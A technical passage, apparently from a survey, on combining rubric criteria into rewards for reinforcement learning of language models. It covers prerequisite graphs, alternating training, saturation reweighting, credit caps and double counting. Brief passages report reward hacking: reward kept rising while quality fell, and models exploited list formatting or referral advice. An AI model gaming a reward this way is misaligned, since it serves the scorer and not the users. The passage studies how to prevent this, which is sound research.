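The paper calls this an expected utility because it is the average number of points an answer would earn if the adjusted scores were true probabilities. The product is exact for a child with one parent or with independent parents, and an approximation otherwise. On HealthBench, rewards computed with the product correlated at 0.997 with rewards from the exact calculation.

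Suppose C1 (emergency care) is a strong prerequisite for the three criteria on causes and warning signs. Q fails C1, so its six points for explanation fall to 1.2 and its reward drops from 0.58 to 0.18. P keeps its 0.50 and now ranks above Q. If Q had hinted at urgency and the judge had scored it 0.5 on C1, the explanation would have kept 60% of its points. R and S still tie at 0.67, because R meets C1 and the graph does not account for the dose.

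Penalties need more care, because GEAR reduces them in the same way. If C1 were also a strong prerequisite for C6, an answer that recommended the unsafe dose and left out the hospital would lose only 0.8 points instead of 4. One of the paper's annotation examples has this problem. The parent is "Mentions the patient is pregnant", and the child penalizes recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. If the judge checks the parent against the answer, an answer that recommends the drug without mentioning the pregnancy receives no penalty. The judge should check conditions like this against the prompt, which the answer can't affect.

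### What GEAR achieved

The researchers trained two models with GRPO on medical, writing and legal prompts, changing only the aggregation rule. Hard gating used the same graph but switched off a child completely when its parent failed. Qwen3-8B was the judge in training, and the larger Qwen3-32B scored the trained models. Each number is an average over three runs.

| Aggregation rule | HealthBench | WritingBench | PLawBench (legal) | Average, Qwen2.5-7B | Average, Llama-3.1-8B |
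|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The three benchmark columns are for Qwen2.5-7B. The standard deviations over the three runs are below one point, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps of six or seven points. The gain also remained when the researchers rescored the models with each benchmark's own grader, including GPT-4.1 for HealthBench. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs, people preferred the GEAR model's answer in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties.

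Hard gating did worse than using no graph. When a noisy judge wrongly fails a parent criterion, every criterion below it loses its credit, much like a false alarm on a veto. Strengthening GEAR's suppression eventually hurt too, lowering Qwen's average to 68.0 at the strongest setting tested.

The content of the graph mattered. Moving the arrows at random lowered the average to 65.6, and giving every arrow the same retention factor gave 70.0. A simpler alternative, which needs no graph, is to write the condition into the child criterion ("if the answer says the reading is normal, ...") and keep the sum. Averaged over both models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, about half the gain from GEAR, which reached 73.3.

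The paper also measured how much credit or penalty got through when a child scored well and its parent didn't. The average fell from 9.2% of the rubric's positive points under the sum to 0.3% under GEAR. But when both parent and child scored at least 0.5, GEAR kept only 27% of the child's score. That is lower than expected, since a child whose only parent has no parents of its own should keep at least half. On 300 cases that people labelled, the figure was 65%, compared with 23% for hard gating.

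### The cost of the graph

Computing the adjusted scores takes about four milliseconds per answer, so nearly all the extra work is in annotation. A language model first labels each criterion as core, additional, penalty or applicability. These labels rule out implausible arrows, such as one from an optional extra to a core requirement. The model then classifies each remaining pair as independent or as one of the three types, and code removes invalid arrows and loops.

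A HealthBench rubric has on average 11.5 criteria, 21.4 candidate pairs and 10.9 final arrows. All 5,000 rubrics together have roughly 107,000 pairs to classify, but each pair needs classifying only once, and the researchers used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to do it.

Errors in the arrows may be a bigger drawback. Two annotators checked 180 arrows and found that 91.7% were valid, and that 87.3% of the valid ones had the right type. So about one arrow in five was invalid or had the wrong type, which would be roughly two per HealthBench rubric if the error rate is the same there. The annotators didn't look for missing arrows. GEAR also can't express some relations, such as two criteria being alternatives to each other.

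### Answers that no weights can favor

Even with perfect prerequisites, a fixed weighted sum has a geometric limit. Suppose three answers have these scores for advice and explanation:

| Answer | Advice | Explanation | Equal-weight mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

None of the three is better than another on both scores, so all of them lie on the front, the set of best available trade-offs. If advice has a share $w$ of the weight, A scores $0.1 + 0.8w$, B scores $0.9 - 0.8w$ and C always scores 0.45. For every $w$, A or B scores at least 0.5, so C never has the highest score.

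On a plot of the scores, C lies below the straight line from A to B. This makes the front non-convex, and no weights can give a point below that line the highest sum. If C had scored 0.55 on both criteria, it would have had the highest sum for any $w$ between about 0.44 and 0.56.

An equally weighted sum gives A and B GRPO advantages of 0.71 each and C an advantage of −1.41. The geometric mean reverses the signs, so training reinforces C, the balanced answer.

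Rejecting C, as a sum does, is sometimes right. A model that wrote A and B equally often would average 0.5 on both scores, which is better than C. But each user gets only one answer, so a patient who receives B doesn't benefit from the good advice in A. How often real rollout groups have scores like these is an open question.

### Training on one group at a time

Another option is to train on one group of criteria at a time instead of combining the groups. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, 2026) sorts HealthBench criteria into five groups: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. Each stage of training, such as one pass through the data, uses the weighted mean of a single group as the reward, and the next stage uses another group.

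Lan trained with both methods on 4,000 HealthBench prompts, using the same number of updates for each, and tested on the other 1,000. Qwen3-32B was the judge in both training and testing.

| Model | Score, all criteria summed | Score, alternating | Seconds per step, summed | Seconds per step, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 | 220 | 90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 | 260 | 120 |
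| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 | 290 | 140 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 | 340 | 180 |

The gains of one to three points are small, and the table has no error bars, but they appear for all four sizes and also for a Llama and a Mistral model. The time saving is large because the judge checks fewer criteria at each step.

Lan's explanation is that averaging reduces the variance of the reward. If five equally weighted groups of criteria have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of 0.3, their mean has 44% of the variance of a single group. In real rollout groups, the variance was 0.10 for the sum and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate groups of criteria. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a smaller spread doesn't by itself weaken the signal. A more likely reason is that under a sum, an answer's weak explanation can cancel the credit for its accuracy, while a training stage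 that rewards only accuracy clearly reinforces that accuracy.

The order of the groups also matters. For the 4B model, five random orders averaged 0.712. Lan also tried a search that briefly trains a copy of the model on each group, tests the copies, and uses the group whose copy did best for the next full stage. With 30% of the data used for these trials, the score reached 0.746 and total training time rose by about 30%. The search chose every group three times in 15 stages, so only the order differed. Lan doesn't say whether the prompts that guided the search were separate from those in the final test. If they weren't, the 0.746 score is optimistic.

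Splitting a rubric can leave a group with only penalties. In one of Lan's examples, the only completeness criterion is a penalty of −50 for failing to mention a monitoring tool. The printed formula divides by the group's total weight, here −50, so an answer that omits the tool would get 1 and an answer that mentions it would get 0. Gunjal and colleagues' formula would also reverse the ranking. Lan's code presumably handles this case differently, but anyone implementing the method from the paper should check this case.

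Alternation is also risky when one group contains a safety criterion. If a stage covers only the explanation criteria, the chest-pain answers score 0 for P, 1 for Q and R, and 0.33 for S. The advantages are −1.35, 0.96, 0.96 and −0.58, so the stage reinforces the dangerous dose and discourages the best answer. A later stage on safety may reverse this, but keeping the safety vetoes active in every stage seems wiser.

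### Matching the rule to the relation

| Relation between the criteria | Suitable rule | Chest-pain example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength on one can make up for weakness on another | Weighted mean | Warning signs and tone |
| An answer needs some of each, and the scores are graded | Geometric or harmonic mean | Precision and recall |
| The weakest part decides the quality of the whole | Minimum | Several steps that must all be safe |
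| One criterion has little value unless another holds | Prerequisite | Explaining causes without urging emergency care |
| The parts have value only together | Conjunctive group | Telling the user both to go to hospital and to go now |
| A failure makes the whole answer unacceptable | Veto | The unsafe dose |
| Nobody can state a fair exchange rate between groups | Alternating training, with vetoes always on | Clear communication and completeness |

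A single rubric can contain several of these relations. Suppose the chest-pain reward has a veto on the unsafe dose, makes C1 a strong prerequisite for the three explanation criteria, and otherwise uses the weighted mean. S then gets 0.67, P 0.50, Q 0.18 and R 0. The two answers that safely send the user to hospital rank highest, and unlike the two vetoes in the previous section, this reward also gives Q and R different scores.

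## Saturation: criteria that no longer tell responses apart

Saturation can mean two things in this field. A criterion is saturated when nearly every answer meets it, so it no longer separates them. Developers usually want to avoid this. They can also make part of a reward saturate on purpose, which is called capped credit. Further gains on one dimension then earn less and less, so that dimension can't dominate the total.

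### How a trivial criterion takes over

All four chest-pain answers have a clear, kind tone, so C5 adds 1/12 to every reward and has no effect on the advantages.

Suppose training has gone well. In a new group of eight, every answer tells the user to go to hospital, names and explains the causes, lists the warning signs and avoids the unsafe dose. Seven answers are kind and one is curt. The kind answers each get a reward of 1, and the curt one gets 11/12, or 0.92. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.38 for each kind answer and −2.65 for the curt one.

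If the eighth answer had been kind but failed to send the user to hospital, its reward would have been 7/12, or 0.58. The advantages would still have been 0.38 for the other seven answers and −2.65 for the eighth. Once the other criteria saturate, training penalizes a curt tone as heavily as failing to send someone with a possible heart attack to hospital. If the judge scores tone unreliably, most of the signal from this prompt is noise.

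Without the division, the curt answer would get −0.07 and the answer that leaves out the hospital would get −0.36, so the weights would matter again. A developer who wants to keep the division could skip groups whose rewards barely differ, but the model would then learn nothing from those groups.

### How common idle criteria are

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, measured saturation on 1,300 prompts, some from HealthBench and some from their own dataset of questions about images. They sampled groups of answers from two models before any rubric training. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were saturated, and another 20% to 33% were dead, meaning that no answer in the group met them. Within the rubrics' categories, saturated and dead criteria together held 45% to 51% of the weight. About half of the criteria with the highest weights were saturated or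 dead.

Dead criteria, which no sampled answer meets, need a different remedy from saturated ones. *RuACT* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and looked at criteria that none of eight answers met. Sampling 64 answers produced a success on only 21% of these criteria. But adding the criterion to the prompt in 100 such cases raised the success rate from about 1% to 91%. The model could meet the criterion but almost never did when it wasn't in the prompt, so reweighting the criterion would have had nothing to reinforce.

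The simplest remedy for saturated criteria is to drop easy prompts before training. Yu and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and kept a prompt only if at least one answer got no credit on an essential criterion. In one dataset, this left 9,551 of 38,870 prompts and lowered the average starting score from 0.82 to 0.42. Filtering before training can't prevent criteria from saturating later, as the model improves. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) filter again between training stages, removing prompts with very high or very low scores.

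### Focal Reward

Another approach keeps the prompts and changes the weights during training. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, move weight from criteria that the best current answers already satisfy to criteria with room for improvement. For each group of answers:

1. The judge compares the answers in pairs and scores them from 0 to 10 on each criterion.
2. Code adds up the scores using the original weights. An answer gains 1 point for narrowly beating another and 2 for clearly beating it, and loses the same amounts for defeats. Its total over all opponents is a provisional reward, $R_i$.
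3. Each answer gets a share $r_i$ proportional to $e^{R_i/T}$, with $T = 10$. If eight answers form a clear ranking, the best gets 34% and the worst 2%.
4. The saturation of criterion $k$ is the average score on it, using these shares, divided by the maximum:

$$P_k = \frac{1}{10}\sum_i r_i\, \bar s_{ik},$$

where $\bar s_{ik}$ is answer $i$'s average score on the criterion over all its comparisons.

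5. The new weight is

$$w_k' \propto w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^{\gamma},$$

with $\gamma = 2$ and a small constant $\epsilon$. Code rescales the weights so that their total doesn't change.

6. Code repeats step 2 with the new weights to get the final rewards. This needs no further calls to the judge.

The exponent makes the shift large. Without $\epsilon$ and before rescaling, a criterion with a saturation of 0.9 keeps 1% of its weight, while one at 0.5 keeps 25%.

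The researchers trained three models and tested them on six benchmarks covering general requests, writing, science and health. These are the average scores:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Fixed equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Fixed weights from GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
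| Focal Reward, starting from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Focal Reward, starting from GPT-4o's weights | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

The better version of Focal Reward beat the best fixed rule by 1.38 to 2.50 points. The version that started from GPT-4o's weights won all 18 comparisons, so the result doesn't depend on picking the better version each time. The table has no error bars, and more than half of the 2.50-point gain comes from one benchmark, Arena-Hard. The veto and the minimum scored three to five points lower than fixed weights, which suggests neither is a good default for ordinary requests.

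In an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, the full method averaged 48.6 over the four general benchmarks, compared with 46.1 for fixed equal weights. Computing the new weights once and then freezing them gave 46.0, so the whole gain seems to depend on continuing to update them. Measuring saturation over all answers equally, instead of favoring the strongest, gave 46.7.

Focal Reward also produced answers 17% to 32% shorter than those from fixed weights. For Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, the shorter answers cut the time per training step by 38%.

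### POW3R

Tyagi and colleagues' method, POW3R, gives more weight to a criterion when some answers in the group meet it and others don't, rather than basing the weight on headroom. So when nearly every answer fails a criterion, POW3R lowers its weight, while Focal Reward raises it.

POW3R starts from a category-balanced reward. The rubric's criteria belong to categories such as truthfulness or style, and the reward is the average of the weighted means for the categories. Each criterion also has a factor $\alpha_j$ for each prompt, which starts at 1 and multiplies its weight. After each pass through the data, POW3R computes a target for the factor:

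$$\hat\alpha_j = \text{clip}\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{g_j}{\bar g},\; 0.67,\; 1.5\right).$$

Here $g_j$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts on criterion $j$ (with a small constant added for stability), and $\bar g$ is the weighted average of these deviations across the criteria in the same category as $j$. The clip keeps the target between 0.67 and 1.5. The factor then moves a fifth of the way from its old value to the target.

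Suppose one category contains C1 (emergency care, weight 5), which every answer meets, and C4 (warning signs, weight 2), which half of them meet. The targets are 0.67 and 1.5. After one pass the weights become 4.67 and 2.2, and C4's share of the category rises from 29% to 32%. If the verdicts stay the same, C4's share eventually approaches 47%, so C1 always keeps more than half.

In standard GRPO, taking weight from a fully saturated criterion and spreading it proportionally over the rest doesn't change the advantages. It only rescales the differences between answers, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that. Deleting C5 from the original chest-pain rubric, for example, would leave all four advantages exactly the same.

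But the categories make a difference. Suppose tone is the only criterion in a second category. Under the category-balanced reward, tone is worth 1/2 and listing warning signs (C4) is worth 1/2 × 2/7, so tone counts 3.5 times as much. C4's share is smaller because C1 still carries weight in the same category, even though it doesn't separate the answers. With POW3R's factors at their limits, tone counts only 2.1 times as much. POW3R also shifts weight among the criteria that do separate the answers, favoring those that split the group evenly.

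(The example also shows a risk in balancing categories, since one trivial criterion can control half the reward if it has a category to itself.)

The researchers trained three models on each dataset with GRPO, averaging three runs per setting. The table shows the test scores, which use fixed weights for every method.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Weighted sum | Category-balanced | POW3R |
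|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, images | 42.6 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, images | 34.1 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, HealthBench | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

POW3R won all six rows, and 24 of 30 comparisons when we include other benchmarks and the share of answers that met every required criterion. However, nearly half of its lead over the weighted sum comes from balancing the categories. The changing weights add 0.8 to 2.2 points. Yazdani and colleagues later used POW3R as a baseline, and found that POW3R scored about 0.9 points above the weighted mean over four datasets. This result is useful independent support, though it also comes from single training runs.

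Tyagi and colleagues also report that POW3R reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. The range is 2 to 3.5 when POW3R is compared with whichever baseline was faster at each score. The published settings imply at most 32 prompts per step, so one pass through the 8,000 image prompts should take at least 250 steps. Every factor stays at 1 during that pass, so POW3R should be identical to the category-balanced reward. But it was already clearly ahead by step 83. Either the runs updated the factors more often than the paper describes, or part of the lead has another cause.

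### Does a mastered criterion decay?

The obvious objection to both methods is that a model may stop doing something once it no longer pays. Suppose the strongest chest-pain answers have a saturation of 0.95 on C1 and tone, and 0.5 on the three explanation criteria. Focal Reward would then change the positive weights as follows (again ignoring $\epsilon$):

| | C1: emergency care | C2, C3 and C4: explanation | C5: tone |
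|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 5 | 2 each | 1 |
| New weight | 0.10 | 3.96 each | 0.02 |

An answer that didn't tell the user to go to hospital would lose less than 1% of the points, and would score higher than one that did but explained slightly less. The saturation estimate may also be slow to reflect the problem, because it depends mainly on the strongest answers. If only weak answers leave out the hospital advice, C1 still looks saturated.

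Huang, Zhao and colleagues sorted criteria by how well the untrained model did on them and measured how often the trained models passed them.

| Domain and model | Hard criteria, fixed weights | Hard criteria, Focal Reward | Easy criteria, fixed weights | Easy criteria, Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 47.4% | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| General, Qwen3-8B | 35.9% | 42.6% | 87.9% | 87.6% |
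| General, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29.4% | 34.5% | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| Science, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0% | 49.4% | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| Science, Qwen3-8B | 41.6% | 49.2% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Science, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 38.4% | 47.5% | 88.7% | 89.2% |

Easy criteria lost at most 0.4 points and gained slightly in science, while hard criteria gained 5 to 10 points. Easy criteria therefore seem unlikely to decay in general, at least over training runs of this length. In POW3R's image experiments, style was already good before training and also stayed slightly above the fixed-weight baselines.

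Averages like these can't rule out worse performance on a rare but vital criterion. A drop of 0.3 points could be harmless noise, or it could mean that the model no longer tells a few patients to go to hospital. POW3R is safer because its factors can't fall below a minimum and because new failures increase the disagreement, which raises the weight again. This recovery is slow, since the factor moves only a fifth of the way on each pass. I expect it would be safest to exempt vetoes and essential criteria from reweighting altogether, but neither paper tests this.

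The other half of the objection is that changing the weights changes what the reward means. A reward of 0.7 early in training and 0.7 later may reflect different priorities, so a developer needs a second score with fixed weights to track progress. The developer's priorities may also lose influence as the weights change. Focal Reward started from either equal weights or GPT-4o's weights, and both ended up split between saturated and unsaturated criteria in very similar proportions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 would mean identical proportions).

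### Writing criteria for the best answers

Reweighting can't help when every criterion is saturated. The rubric then needs new criteria that separate good answers from excellent ones. Zhang and colleagues aimed to develop such criteria in *Chasing the Tail*.

They start from a mathematical argument that errors among the best answers do the most damage. Suppose training maximizes the reward $r$ minus a penalty, with coefficient $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The ideal result is a model that writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

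$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The exponential gives much more weight to high rewards. If the original model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, answers from the top tenth make up 63% of what the trained model writes, and those from the bottom tenth less than 0.01%. Errors in ranking the best answers therefore misdirect most of the training, while errors in ranking bad answers do little harm.

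A model in training seldom produces excellent answers, so the researchers collected them from stronger models. They refined each rubric in rounds:

1. Score all the collected answers with the current rubric and take the top two.
2. Ask GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them.
3. Add that difference to the rubric as a new criterion, or use it to sharpen an old one.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each version of the rubrics. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and diverse pairs from a pool of 16 answers by several strong models. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B on medical prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The last column shows how often the rubric picked the better of two high-quality answers, counting ties as errors.

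| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Accuracy on high-quality pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% |
| Refined on 1 good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% |
| Refined on 1 great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% |
| Refined on 4 great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% |
| Refined on 4 great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% |

Refining the rubrics on great answers clearly helped and delayed reward hacking. The win rate began to fall after about 60 steps with the first rubrics, even though the reward kept rising, but held up until about step 160 with the last ones. The theory doesn't fully explain the results, since diverse pairs gave the best model but slightly lower accuracy on high-quality answers than four great pairs. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged which answers won, but the order on HealthBench is nearly the same.

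This refinement happens before training, so the new criteria can saturate too. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adds criteria to suit the current model. It gives a language model two answers and the existing rubric, with instructions to write a new criterion only if the answers have verifiable faults that the rubric misses and no existing criterion separates them. *RuACT* proposes judging a saturated criterion in finer detail while keeping its total weight the same, so C1 doesn't lose importance.

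### Capping what one dimension can earn

Capping credit addresses compensation, such as Q beating P because of its explanation. Suppose the three explanation criteria are worth 6 points together, and we cap their combined credit at 4.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| With explanation capped at 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Advantage with the cap | −0.23 | −1.15 | −0.23 | 1.61 |

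S is now clearly first and Q last, without changing the weights or adding a veto. R still ties with P despite its dangerous dose, so the cap doesn't replace a veto. The cap also removes the reward for meeting the third explanation criterion after the first two.

A softer version reduces the credit gradually. Any concave function, meaning one that gets flatter as the score rises, does this. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* describes such a rule in words, saying that gains on a dimension beyond a threshold earn diminishing returns, to encourage balanced improvement. For scores from 0 to 1, for example, a rule could give full credit up to 0.6 and a fifth of the usual credit above that. An answer that scores 1.0 for explanation and 0.4 for advice has a plain average of 0.70, while one that scores 0.7 and 0.6 has a plain average of 0.65. The softer cap changes these averages to 0.54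 and 0.61, so the more balanced answer ranks higher.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues used this saturation rule alongside vetoes and other methods in a system that raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average from 65.3 to 70.5 on seven benchmarks. That result is for the whole system, so we can't tell from it what the saturation rule contributed. The system also includes a function with the opposite effect, which stretches differences among high scores so that the best answers don't bunch together.

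The idea of flattening high rewards is older than rubric training. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, applied it to reward models trained on human preferences. For such a model, the gap between an answer's reward $r$ and a reference answer's reward $r_{\text{ref}}$ gives the log-odds that people prefer the answer. They replaced the raw reward with

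$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

which is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference.

| Probability of beating the reference | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward gap (log-odds) | −0.20 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 6.91 |
| Transformed reward | −0.80 | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

If $\beta$ is 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the ratio of the 0.999 answer's probability to the 0.99 answer's by ten. Training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01. The smaller factor seems sensible, because people would hardly notice the difference between the two answers and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

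The transformation also changes how rewards combine. Suppose one answer has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw rewards add up to the same total. The transformed rewards favor the first answer, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, and 0.9 × 0.9 is about 1.8 times 0.45 × 0.99. If the two judgments are independent, the sum is the log-probability that the answer beats the reference on both. The penalty for a low score has no limit, so one very bad dimension can still give an answer a low total.

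In the experiments, transformed rewards gave better models than raw ones at every penalty strength, and the models relied less on tricks such as formatting everything as a list or telling users to consult a professional. The results depended heavily on the reference value. The experiments on helpfulness alone set it near the 85th percentile of rewards for the original model's answers to each prompt, and using zero for every prompt did worse than no transformation. With two rewards, the reference values act somewhat like weights, because lowering one makes that reward saturate sooner and training then concentrates on the other.

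Wang and colleagues didn't use GRPO, which can undo a smooth cap because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, if four answers differ on only one dimension, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.999, their transformed rewards differ by less than 0.01, but their advantages are −0.58 for the first three and 1.73 for the last. A smooth cap therefore works in GRPO only when the answers also differ on something else that can outweigh the flattened dimension. A hard cap avoids this problem because it gives exact ties.

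Flattening high rewards is in some tension with Zhang and colleagues' argument in *Chasing the Tail* that the best answers matter most. Whether to cap a dimension probably depends on the judge. If the judge can't reliably tell a very good explanation from an excellent one, a cap keeps training from optimizing for the judge's errors. If a sharper criterion would let the judge tell them apart, a cap discards the part of the signal that Zhang and colleagues found most valuable.

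## Correlated criteria and double counting

Capping the credit for explanation put Q below P, but it didn't address why Q scored so well. C2 gives 2 points for naming possible causes, and C3 gives 2 more for explaining them. An answer can hardly explain a cause without naming it, so Q earns 4 points for largely the same passage. This is called double counting, where one property of an answer earns credit under several overlapping criteria.

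If we merge C2 and C3 into a single criterion with a weight of 2, the positive weights add up to 10 instead of 12.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, C2 and C3 separate | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weighted mean, C2 and C3 merged | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Advantage in GRPO, merged | −0.23 | −1.15 | −0.23 | 1.61 |

Merging the criteria puts P ahead of Q, so the overlap alone had put Q ahead. But the order changes only because the merge removes 2 points. If the merged criterion had a weight of 4, all four answers would keep their old rewards. A developer has to decide both whether two criteria test the same thing and how many points it should be worth.

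### Four reasons for two criteria to agree

C2 and C3 get identical verdicts on all four answers, so their correlation is 1. A high correlation can have several causes, some of them harmless.

| Relation | Example | Double counting? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Clear writing" and "Clarity of prose" | Yes |
| One criterion contains the other | Explaining causes and naming them | Usually |
| One criterion is a prerequisite for the other | Code that compiles and code that passes its tests | No |
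| Good answers tend to have both qualities | Factual accuracy and clarity | No |

Aich and colleagues give two tests for telling these apart. The main test is whether the criteria provide different information about the answer or reward the same property again. The other is to imagine deleting a criterion. It is redundant if the rubric would still evaluate the same things and only the distribution of points would change. They exempt prerequisites that measure something distinct. A rule like GEAR's suits those better than deletion.

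Containment is the hardest case. An answer that lists causes without explaining them meets C2 but not C3, so deleting C2 would give it no more credit than an answer that omits the causes. Together the two criteria form a scale of 0, 2 and 4 points. That is reasonable if the developer thinks a full explanation of the causes is worth 4 points, almost as much as sending the user to hospital. If the developer gave each criterion 2 points without noticing the overlap, reducing both to 1 point would correct the total and keep the three levels. Q would again get 0.50 and P 0.60.

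Software can help find candidates for these tests. Aich and colleagues' redundancy score measures the similarity of each pair of criteria and averages the values of 0.8 or higher. When they deliberately damaged 60 rubrics in eight ways, the score responded only when they inserted paraphrases. However, because the score is an average, a rubric with one pair at 0.9 scores the same as a rubric with ten such pairs.

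Merging criteria also carries a risk. When the researchers combined unrelated criteria, the rubrics' average relevance to the task rose because each compound criterion touched on more of the task. Rewarding a rubric-writing model for average relevance would therefore push it toward long compound criteria, which judges often credit after checking only one part. The researchers recommend always reporting the number of criteria alongside such a measure.

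### Shares of the reward's variance

To see how much a criterion influences the ranking, we can measure its share of the reward's variance within the rollout group. If $R$ is the raw sum and $s_k$ the verdict on criterion $k$, the share is

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{w_k \,\text{Cov}(s_k, R)}{\text{Var}(R)}.$$

The covariance is positive when answers that meet the criterion tend to have higher totals. The shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding, but a single share can be negative or exceed 100%.

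| Criterion | Share, C2 and C3 separate | Share, C2 and C3 merged |
|---|---|---|
| C1: emergency care | 45% | 132% |
| C2 and C3: causes | 73% | −63% |
| C4: warning signs | 91% | 11% |
| C5: tone | 0% | 0% |
| C6: unsafe dose (penalty) | −109% | 21% |

These shares are very different from the weights. Before the merge, C2 and C3 together have more influence than C1, although C1 has more points. The penalty has a negative share because R's total is above average. After the merge, R's total falls slightly below average, so the penalty's share becomes positive. The share for causes becomes negative because the two answers that discuss them, Q and R, both have serious faults.

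Suppose a rubric has three criteria with equal weights and equal variances, where two are exact copies and the third is independent of them. The copies hold 67% of the weight, but they act as one criterion with double the weight. Doubling a weight quadruples the variance it contributes, so the copies account for 80% of the variance in the total score. Double counting can therefore distort a ranking more than you would expect from the weights.

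### The effective number of criteria

Correlation also limits how much a long rubric can tell us. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, a paper from Meta, work out a simple case in which every criterion is an equally good but imperfect sign of which answer is better. If there are $m$ criteria and each pair has errors with correlation $r$, their total is as reliable as the total of

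$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent criteria.

| Number of criteria | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Twenty criteria whose errors correlate at 0.3 provide about as much evidence as three independent ones. Adding 80 more of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number of independent criteria cannot exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation.

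The formula concerns errors that criteria share. Two criteria can also agree because both are right, which does no harm. Like Dawes's predictions, the formula treats every criterion as a sign of something else, and C1 doesn't fit that assumption.

### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Shen, Qiu and colleagues build a complete method on this reasoning, called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). Suppose one of two answers is truly better. Write $Y = 1$ if it is the first and $Y = -1$ if it is the second, and let each criterion vote for one of them in the same way. They make two assumptions:

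- Each criterion votes for the better answer more often than not. Its average vote is $\mu_k Y$, where $\mu_k$ is positive and is called the criterion's edge.
- The rest of each vote is noise. Extreme errors are rare, and no two criteria have perfectly correlated noise.

If the noise has the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ whichever answer is better, the chance that the weighted vote picks the wrong answer is at most

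$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\mathbf{w}^\top \boldsymbol{\mu})^2}{2\,\mathbf{w}^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}}\right).$$

The numerator grows when the criteria are more informative, and the denominator grows when they make the same mistakes. The bound is loose. For 20 equally weighted criteria that are each right 70% of the time, with noise correlated at 0.3, it only guarantees an error rate below 75%, while a normal approximation gives about 23%. With independent noise, the bound is 15% and the approximation gives less than 3%. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what a rubric needs than for predicting how often it will fail.

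RRD tries to raise the numerator and lower the denominator as follows:

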